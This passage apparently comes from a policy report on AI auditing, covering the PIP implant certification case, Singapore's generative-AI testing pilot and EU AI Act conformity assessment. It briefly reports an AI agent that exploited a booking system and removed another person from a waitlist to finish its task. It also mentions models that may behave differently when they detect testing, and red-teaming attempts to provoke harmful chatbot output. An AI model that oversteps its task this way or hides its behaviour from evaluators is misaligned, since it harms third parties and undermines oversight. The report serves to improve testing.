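The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But they had "a duty to be alert", so if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that notified bodies' role is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation.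 Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, asked whether the ruling had increased uncertainty, since national courts apply different rules.

French courts have disagreed with one another about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in 2018 because TÜV had "an obligation of vigilance" (Medical Xpress, 2018), and the appeal court in Paris found it liable in 2021.

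In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the main part of that decision. By September 2006, TÜV had known of enough warning signs, including the missing gel and repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, to justify an unannounced visit. That would have given PIP no time to hide the drums. In a distributor's case, the court sent one question back for retrial because the gel figures had looked suspicious well before 2006. In another judgment that day, the Cour de cassation (2023) faulted an appeal court for dating the harm from April 2001, even though that court had found that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004.

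The court also criticised TÜV Rheinland France, the sister company that supplied most of the auditors. These auditors had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certificate. Their company had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it, to the point of setting the notified body's fee. TÜV Rheinland could still have been careless even though, as it points out, the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

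Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer otherwise, and it may be the victims' only source of compensation if the client goes bankrupt. But it can be slow to discipline a certifier, as the French litigation was still unfinished 13 years after the fraud came to light. If courts hold auditors responsible for frauds they could not realistically have found, auditors may raise their fees or refuse risky clients. Some US proposals for licensed AI auditors include protection from liability, which would reduce that risk but also weaken the incentive to be careful.

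The EU responded to the scandal mainly by changing the inspections. Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the revision of the medical device rules. The regulation adopted in 2017 requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. The old directive did not routinely require either.

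That change may not last. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the trade association of German testing companies, warns that a reform proposed by the European Commission would largely abolish unannounced audits. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband again complained of fewer independent checks. Its members sell these checks, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them.

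### Choosing and paying AI auditors

The implant case is a single failure, and it became famous because it was so bad. It can't show how often certified manufacturers cheat, or whether TÜV would have caught PIP if someone else had paid the fee. An independent auditor that announced its visits and focused on paperwork could also have missed the fraud. The evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty therefore comes mostly from Gujarat.

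Writers on AI audits sometimes read too much into that experiment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which favours letting a regulator choose the auditors or paying them from a central fund, cites it as showing that audits were more accurate when the government paid for them from a common pool. But payment was only one of the four changes, and the researchers had raised the money for the study. The paper also has evidence closer to AI, a "cooperative audit" in which the hiring-software vendor Pymetrics helped to frame the auditors' questions.

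Several writers want to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving a group of auditors the developer did not select access to a general-purpose model before its release. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by independence. To get the top grade, auditors must have enforceable access rights and be appointed and paid by a party other than the audited company. Most outside audits of algorithms fall a grade lower because the audited company pays.

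Brundage and colleagues agree that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result, but they are more cautious about copying rules from other industries. The field may need different safeguards because so few people can audit the most advanced models, and many of those people own shares in the companies concerned. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would allow exceptions if auditors justify and prominently disclose them.

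Specialization among AI assessors is an obstacle to random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they all measured the same short list of pollutants. A random draw among AI assessors could send a specialist in hiring bias to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in accountancy. For the largest AI developers, it would probably make more sense for a regulator to assign an auditor from a short list of qualified firms for several years.

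Repeat measurement is harder to transfer to AI audits. Two competent laboratories measuring sulphur dioxide in the same chimney should get similar results, because they use the same method and the law sets a numerical limit. If one auditor reports that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of test questions and a second finds 6%, the first may have been dishonest, or the two may have used different questions, definitions of harm or versions of the chatbot. Paying auditors to agree would then reward them for using the same method, whether or not it was a good one.

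Repeat measurement could already work for narrower tasks. A second auditor given the same hiring records should calculate the same impact ratios, and such checks would quickly have exposed the New York auditors who used random numbers as test data.

Some auditors now use AI systems to do part of the checking, which creates a non-financial kind of dependence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to have the same blind spots. If each misses 10% of faults, only 1% of faults will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 5.5% will when the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

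The paper also argues that even full access to a model is not enough unless someone has verified that the files are genuine. TÜV's auditors had the same problem, since PIP gave them plenty of documents about a gel it often did not use.

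## Singapore's pilot of independent testing for generative AI applications

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that use generative AI with outside firms that specialise in testing it. The Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for telecoms and media. The pilot had the firms test what an AI system does, whereas TÜV's auditors mostly read PIP's documents and New York's bias auditors mostly work from hiring records.

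The pilot tested whole applications, each consisting of a large language model and the instructions, documents, filters and other software that a company has put around it. A good score for the model alone is weak evidence of how well the application will work. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model topping a leaderboard may still fail once someone connects it to specialist data or builds it into a longer workflow.

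### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 16 testing firms and 17 deployers, the organisations that supplied the applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Canada, Germany and Taiwan. Some deployers and testing firms paired up on their own, and the Foundation matched others. The deployers came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Their applications included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve served people inside an organisation, and five served the public or customers.

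The organisers required an outside firm to do the testing and excluded checks on whether a company had followed its procedures. Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate output was the most common choice, with 15 cases, followed by breaches of industry or company rules and harmful content, with nine each, while only five deployers chose unfair bias.

Testing ran from March to May 2025. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, much of it deciding what to test, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Only five used a ready-made benchmark, since no public benchmark covers, for example, one bank's internal rules on investment advice.

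The report contains no scores. IMDA and the Foundation "sought no access to the actual results", probably because few companies would have volunteered otherwise. The report therefore describes how testers work, and readers can't tell from it whether any of the 17 applications was good enough for its purpose. The pilot also set no requirements for the applications to meet, so no test could lead to a statement of conformity.

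### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads doctors' reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue removed during them. It summarises the findings and recommends when the patient should have the next examination, following US guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe tested the application.

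The hospital worried about wrong facts in the summary and recommendations that departed from the guidelines. It wanted to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. It already had an automated quality score from an open-source toolkit but did not know whether to trust it. Such a score may give every statement in a report equal weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

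The hospital built the test set from about 100 anonymised past reports. For each report, its experts recorded the correct recommendation and the correct values of eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps.

SoftServe then wrote Python scripts to do the grading. One check compared the application's eight facts with the experts' answers, and another compared the recommendations. The scripts also contained the guidelines as rules, so they could check whether the application's recommendation followed from its own facts. Another check flagged contradictions, such as a report that listed no adenomas (a type of polyp) but gave a size for the largest one. The whole exercise took the two teams about 30 hours.

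The scores are confidential, but the case study includes some findings. The application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts. This can happen when one large polyp is enough to require an early examination, so miscounting the small ones doesn't change the recommendation. A tester who checked only the recommendation would have counted these cases as successes. SoftServe also found unusual cases that its own scripts did not handle, so some apparent failures could have been faults in the test.

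Another finding is less convincing. The case study reports that extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, as the application did. But the answer key came from the one-at-a-time method, so the comparison favored that method regardless of its accuracy.

### An anti-money-laundering assistant

The testing firm Resaro examined FinMate, an assistant that the software company Tookitaki makes for clients who have to detect money laundering. FinMate generates written narrations, and Tookitaki's main concern was their accuracy.

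Resaro started with 100 queries typical of normal use. It then altered them, for example by injecting errors or making the numbers or logic inconsistent, to see how FinMate handled messy input.

Resaro checked whether each narration included the key amounts, dates, names and instructions, and whether it stated them correctly. It reported the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the mentioned details that are correct, and recall is the share of all the key details that the narration states correctly. If a case contains ten key details and the narration mentions nine, eight of them correctly, precision is 8/9, or 89%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%.

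Resaro also measured faithfulness, which is how closely the text keeps to its source. The AI Verify Foundation warns that this term has two meanings. It can mean that the source supports every statement, or only that the source contradicts none of them. If the source gave no payment date and FinMate invented one, the text would fail under the first definition and pass under the second. A reader who sees only "95% faithful" can't tell which definition the tester used. Tookitaki's scores are not public either.

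### What a score can establish

Suppose the hospital had required the application to get all eight facts right in at least 90% of reports. This is much stricter than requiring 90% of facts to be right. If the application gets each fact right 99% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will get all eight right in only about 92% of reports (0.99⁸).

Suppose SoftServe had found all eight facts correct in 92 of 100 reports. The score is above 90%, but another 100 reports would probably have given a slightly different one. An application with a true success rate of exactly 90% would score 92% or more about a third of the time.

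A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. For a true success rate *p* and a sample of *n* reports, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% interval contains every value of *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. For 92 out of 100, it runs from about 85% to 96%. Since the required 90% is well inside that interval, the test does not establish that the application meets the requirement. A score of 920 out of 1,000 would establish this, because its interval runs from about 90.2% to 93.5%.

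A weak result can be just as inconclusive. An application that scored 86 out of 100 would have an interval of about 78% to 91%, so the test would not prove that it falls short of 90%. A standard therefore has to specify whether the whole interval or only the score must be above the threshold. If the whole interval must be, the vendor has to pay for a test large enough to show that it is. If only the score must be, many applications that don't meet the requirement will pass.

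| Independent test cases | 95% interval for a score of 92% | Highest plausible failure rate if no case fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81–97% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 85–96% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 87–95% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.2–93.5% | 0.3% |

The last column matters for failures that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. If 1% of answers are harmful, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials (0.99^300). A tester who finds no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. An application that answers 100,000 questions a day could still give up to about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

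The pilot's report understates how many prompts (inputs to the model) are needed to detect rare failures. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that grew out of the pilot, repeats the error.

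The Starter Kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. Those numbers are reasonable for finding common faults before a launch but too small to support most claims about rare ones. The kit also asks deployers to set their pass mark before testing, so that they aren't tempted to change it after seeing the results. One of its examples is Litmus, a service that tests Singapore government chatbots with 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe answers. A chatbot can pass with 1,520 safe answers, but it would need about 1,538 for the whole 95% confidence interval to be above the pass mark.

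All these figures assume that the test cases are independent. If a tester makes five versions of each of 100 queries, she has 500 results but not 500 independent trials, because an application that fails one version will often fail the others. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the 500 results carry about as much information as 167 independent ones.

She cannot solve this by running the same prompts again. Repetition is still useful, because *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) notes that a model can give inconsistent answers to an identical query, even on settings meant to prevent this. Running 100 prompts ten times each shows how much the application's answers vary on those prompts, but not how it would handle another 900.

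### When an AI model does the grading

Python scripts can compare numbers, but they can't judge whether an answer is polite or a translation sounds natural. Human experts can, but they are slow and expensive. Testers had a language model grade some of the output in at least 13 of the pilot's 17 cases. They also used human reviewers in at least 13 cases, often to check the language model's grades.

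An AI grader's mistakes do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose 100 of an application's 2,000 answers are bad, and the grader catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would miss 20 bad answers and flag 95 good ones, so it would count 175 bad answers instead of 100.

| | Answers | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 80 |
| Good | 1,900 | 95 |
| Total | 2,000 | 175 |

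The grader flags 175 of 2,000 answers as failures, a rate of 8.75% when the true rate is 5%, and more than half of the flagged answers are good. It would also flag 5% of a perfect application's answers. If the true failure rate were 40%, it would flag 35%, so the grader overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. A larger test would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this bias.

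A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the result. She subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate: (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 5%. To learn the error rates, she needs people to grade a sample of the same answers, but that sample may contain few bad ones. If experts review 100 answers and find five bad ones, of which the AI grader caught four, its catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. It would be better to have the experts review extra answers that are likely to be bad, as long as the tester allows for this when calculating the rates.

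The error rates may also differ between applications. IMDA warns that AI graders can be inconsistent between runs and tend to favour longer answers, so a chatbot that gives long answers may score higher than an equally good one that gives short answers. A partner at PwC, one of the pilot's testers, mentions a risk of bias when the grader and the application use the same family of models, though PwC had not observed it in its own assessments.

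The Foundation's free testing software makes such grading easy. In the example from AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a test for data leaks, connects OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader, chooses the number of prompts, and receives a grade from A to E. A buyer who sees only the letter can't know how many prompts the test used or how often the grader was wrong.

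### Whether the test resembles real use

A confidence interval applies only to the population of cases that the tester sampled. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of routine questions correctly but only 70% of unusual ones. It will score about 95% on a test in which 90% of the questions are routine. If 40% of real users' questions are unusual, its success rate in practice will be about 87%, and testing more prompts in the original proportions would not reveal this.

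The best sample would be a random selection of real queries, which testers in the pilot did not have. The hospital's past reports came close because they were real documents, but it is unclear from the case study whether the hospital chose them at random. Other testers had to invent their data. For a chatbot about road safety, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot relied on. This is an easy way to get hundreds of questions, but it probably misses those that real users ask and the document doesn't answer.

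Two testers built very different test sets for Changi Airport's chatbot. Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to imagine types of traveller, then generated many prompts that such people might write. Among other things, it looked for refusals of questions that the chatbot should have answered. PRISM Eval used red-teaming, making thousands of attempts to provoke harmful content in six categories. The share of these attacks that succeed is useful for comparing two versions of the chatbot or judging how much effort an attacker would need, but it is not an estimate of how many ordinary travellers will see harmful content.

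After launch, a deployer can compare the test with actual use by sampling the application's logs, if it keeps them and privacy rules allow it. Even with realistic prompts, test results may be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### When an update makes a result void

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which sets out the terms for approving testing firms, says that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. But if every small change voided a result, hardly any result for a live application would stay valid for a month.

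IMDA recommends that deployers repeat the original tests after a significant change, such as a new model, new instructions to the model, a new feature or a connection to another system. For scheduled reviews, a small selection of the original prompts is enough. If users report problems that the tests missed, the deployer should add new prompts. An application may need retesting even if the deployer has changed nothing, because the underlying model or the application's users may have changed.

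A small sample of test cases can detect only a large drop in quality. If an application scored 920 out of 1,000 before an update and 46 out of 50 afterwards, both scores are 92%, but its true rate after the update could be as low as 81%.

Reusing the full set of prompts works much better because the tester can compare the answers one by one. Suppose the score falls from 920 to 900 out of 1,000. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance if the tester used two separate sets of prompts. With the same prompts, the tester might find that 30 answers went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the update had made no real difference.

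The drawback is that developers learn the test and can tune an application to those 1,000 prompts. SoftServe suspected that something similar might have happened with the hospital's instructions to its model. A tester can keep some prompts secret and replace a share of them each time, but this makes the comparison less exact.

Repeated testing also gives a deployer more chances to pass. With a pass mark of 92 out of 100, an application with a true success rate of 90% has about a one-in-three chance of passing each attempt with fresh prompts. Over three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 69%. A certificate that reports only the last attempt would omit any earlier failures, so a sound scheme needs a record of every attempt.

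### From the pilot to accredited testers

Participants in the pilot asked for a way to recognise competent testers and for common standards, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. The pilot did not check whether two firms would agree, since even the airport's two testers did different work.

Singapore has since acted on both requests. In July 2025, IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025), the sandbox also accepts AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, and is open to industry regulators. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) counted 30 tested applications by May 2026, a total that appears to include the original 17. The latest group of 13 included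 two hiring tools.

IMDA published the finished Starter Kit in January 2026, adding bias in decisions to the four risks in its 2025 draft. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard builds on the kit and should make test results easier to reproduce and compare. That would also make it easier for regulators abroad to accept the results.

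A second kit, for testing agents, followed on 14 October 2026. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive cited an incident in which an agent assigned to book a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent had completed the booking could have missed this.

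On the same day, the Foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that accreditation covers only specific kinds of testing.

The Foundation has ties to the firms it accredits. All five were on the pilot's list of testers, and the Starter Kit lists Resaro as a premier member of the Foundation. The Foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, because it wants the market to grow. None of this shows that it favoured anyone, and in a new field the competent firms are likely to be the ones it already knows. But a customer might trust the accreditation more if it came from a body without those ties. Singapore has a separate national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, which has run a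 programme for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 since February 2025.

The criteria the Foundation published before the launch cover a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. They do not address who chooses and pays the tester, or provide for a second firm to repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

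## The EU AI Act's standards, self-assessments and notified bodies

Companies in Singapore can choose whether to have an AI application tested. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead requires a conformity assessment before certain "high-risk" AI systems can be sold or put into use in the EU. For most of these systems, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, called the provider, carries out the assessment itself.

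None of these assessments is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, days before the first ones were due. It also rewrote part of Article 43, which determines who assesses which systems.

### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

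A provider can claim an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider must register the system and document its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which rules out a tool that scores job applicants. Giving the score less weight would not change the tool's status in the EU, though it can let an employer in New York avoid that city's audit law.

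The Act also covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product's own law must require third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger still counts. Software that decides which floor the lift serves next only improves performance, so it does not normally count unless its failure could endanger people.

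The amendment moved machinery from this group to another, which includes cars and aircraft and to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The laws on those products are meant to incorporate the Act's requirements instead. For machinery, the Commission has to write the new rules in time for them to apply by August 2028.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Compulsory from |
|---|---|---|---|
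| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses except biometrics | Internal control | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Internal control or notified body, as the provider chooses | Optional | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards missing or only partly applied | Assessment of the quality system and technical file | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
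| Medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, cars, aircraft | Set by the law on each product | Depends on that law | August 2028 for machinery; no date for most others |

### A vendor assesses its own hiring tool

Suppose a vendor wants to launch a CV-screening tool in early 2028. Under Article 43 of the Act, it follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The vendor first needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing and testing the tool, handling data and dealing with problems after the sale. It then checks that this system complies with Article 17.

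Next the company compiles a technical file and checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security. It must also confirm that it designed the tool as the file describes, and that its plan for monitoring the tool after launch matches the file. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the file.

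If the vendor is satisfied that the tool conforms, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in a public EU database. It can then start selling the tool. ISO/IEC terminology classifies this process as a declaration rather than a certification.

If the tool runs on another company's language model, the vendor may not know enough about the model to complete the file. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amendment added fines for breaking this duty.

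The vendor has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act sets no measure of bias, such as New York's impact ratio, and no limit on how much is allowed. The Act does help with the missing data that made so many New York audits inconclusive. It lets a provider process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would not do. The provider must not let other parties access the data and must delete it after correcting the bias. These safeguards protect applicants' privacy, but they could make it hard for anyone else to repeat the vendor's bias test.

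The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the grounds that professional certifiers have limited experience with risks of this kind. It presents the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses.

Until then, outside scrutiny of the hiring tool comes from national market surveillance authorities, which can demand the technical file once the tool is on sale. A body that enforces equality law can get documents through these authorities if its work requires them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, so a vendor has much more to lose than an employer in New York. The effect of these fines will depend on how often the authorities inspect tools, and New York's experience suggests that they shouldn't wait for complaints.

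An update can also outdate the vendor's assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal control involves a single check of the quality system, with no later surveillance of whether the vendor follows it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the vendor initially decides whether a change is substantial.

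### A notified body assesses a face-recognition system

Suppose a company wants to sell a port operator software that picks out people on a watch list from camera footage, and the operator may legally use it. The company can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or has applied common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can issue when suitable standards are lacking. Otherwise it must go to a notified body and follow Annex VII.

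The company picks the notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another one. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical file. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant and necessary, ask for more evidence, and request further tests. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run tests itself.

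A notified body may look inside the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Casper and colleagues consider this white-box access necessary for a rigorous audit. If the training data does not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again.

If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most four years. During that time, the body periodically audits the company's quality system and may test the software again. The company must also report planned changes that could affect compliance. Annex VII does not require unannounced audits, although advance notice helped the implant maker PIP hide its use of industrial silicone.

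A company normally chooses and pays its own assessor. The 2026 amendment created an exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The company still pays the notified body directly, much as plants in Gujarat now pay auditors they did not choose. Unlike the Gujarat scheme, the EU's has no repeat measurements to check the assessor's work.

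### Accreditation and notification

A testing company that announces an accreditation for biometric AI may not be a notified body, because notification is a separate decision by a government authority. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* defines notification as officially informing the Commission and the other member states that an authority has verified and designated the assessor. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur handles notification for radio equipment and will do the same for AI in radio equipment. Accreditation is the preferred way for an assessor to prove its competence, but only notification allows it to carry out assessments under the Act.

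Any count of notified bodies therefore has to come from NANDO, the Commission's public database of notifications, not from press releases about accreditation. The scope of each entry matters as much as the total. The amendment introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. To assess the watch-list software, a notified body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for AI that processes images and video. A body with only the codes for emotion recognition and audio could not assess this company's software.

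The number of bodies notified under the AI Act will at first understate how many can assess AI in products. Bodies already notified under product laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts, can assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked certain points about their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. A body that applies under several laws at once can often make a single application. The arrangement for already notified bodies does not cover stand-alone biometric systems, so providers of those systems could have to wait if few bodies obtain the right codes.

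Europe's accreditation bodies recommend that assessors under Annex VII be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues agree, because an assessor accredited only to audit management systems is not competent to assess the technical system.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have contained only general requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The process starts when the Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations and committees.

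JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts come from the national standards bodies. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered as observers. It said they attend meetings and explain the law to the experts, but have no vote and do not write any of the text. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then to a vote of the national members.

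The Commission then checks the standard against the law and its own request. Its checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only once this reference is published. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

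Suppose a cited standard on training data requires a provider to record where each dataset came from and to test for under-represented groups by a set method. A hiring-tool vendor that does both is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption does not extend to anything the standard leaves out. Neither the presumption nor the CE marking prevents a person harmed by the product from suing for damages.

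Standards are voluntary, so the hiring-tool vendor could choose another method and justify it. Without a standard, the vendor still assesses itself, but only against the law's general wording. The face-recognition company cannot assess itself unless a standard exists. Once the standards arrive, both companies will have more legal certainty, and outside checking of biometric systems will probably decline.

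### The missed deadlines

In its first request, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission wrote that it was concerned by the delay and had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the Act.

Part of the trouble was the quality of the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also decided that the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit the quality management requirements in Article 17, partly because the two use "risk" differently, so JTC 21 had to produce a separate European standard, EN 18286.

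The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, they postponed the rules because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

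A provider forced to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the authorities would accept, and a maker of biometric systems would have needed a notified body when the system for providing them was barely in place. But the delay means that the people these systems assess will wait longer for protection. It also rewards late delivery of standards, since companies that help draft them may not want the rules to apply soon.

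The effect will last beyond December 2027. The Act covers a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling version 3 of its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version to new customers without any assessment. The only exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Most AI products change too often for the exemption to protect them for long, but it gives vendors a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

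The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications, though it would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering issuing guidance to make up for the lack of standards. Guidance would help hiring-tool vendors understand the law, but it gives no presumption of conformity and would not let biometric providers avoid a notified body.

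The amendment requires the Commission to request more standards that help manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and the relevant product law together. These should build on the harmonised AI standards, so delays to the harmonised standards would delay them too.

### Procedures designed for other products

Jacobs and colleagues have made the most detailed study of how the Act's procedures fit together. All four work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, but write in their own names. They listed every type of product covered by the product laws to which the AI Act then applied directly, and worked out which assessment procedures the manufacturer of each type may use.

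Most of these laws build their procedures from a common set of modules, labelled A to H. For a middle category of protective equipment, for example, manufacturers combine modules B and C. A notified body examines the design of one type of product (module B), and the manufacturer makes sure that everything it produces matches that type (module C). This works as long as the product stays the same.

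Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination doesn't work for AI. The performance of a system that keeps learning can get worse after the examination, and nobody can fully predict how a black-box system will behave from inspecting it once. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and has to return later to check whether it does so in practice. Annex VII provides for both. Modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit of the quality system, and the original Article 43 of the AI Act did not add one, so a notified body could have approved an AI safety component after reading the technical file, without asking how its maker would notice that it had begun to fail.

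The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment would have added the audit of the quality system but removed the compulsory check of the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this only reversed the problem. Where a product law relied on module H, which covers quality assurance, an assessor could have approved the company's procedures without examining the AI system.

Their article came out on 17 July 2026 and discusses only the proposal. The final text, published a week later, largely meets this objection. Article 43 now requires an assessment of the quality system, keeps the checks of the technical file and the power to run tests, and adds the periodic surveillance from Annex VII. The Act will therefore require closer scrutiny of AI in a medical device or a lift than of a hiring tool.

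Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps this option for manufacturers that also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It is unclear who would then assess the quality system, since the Annex VII provisions describe work for a notified body. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection. It can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

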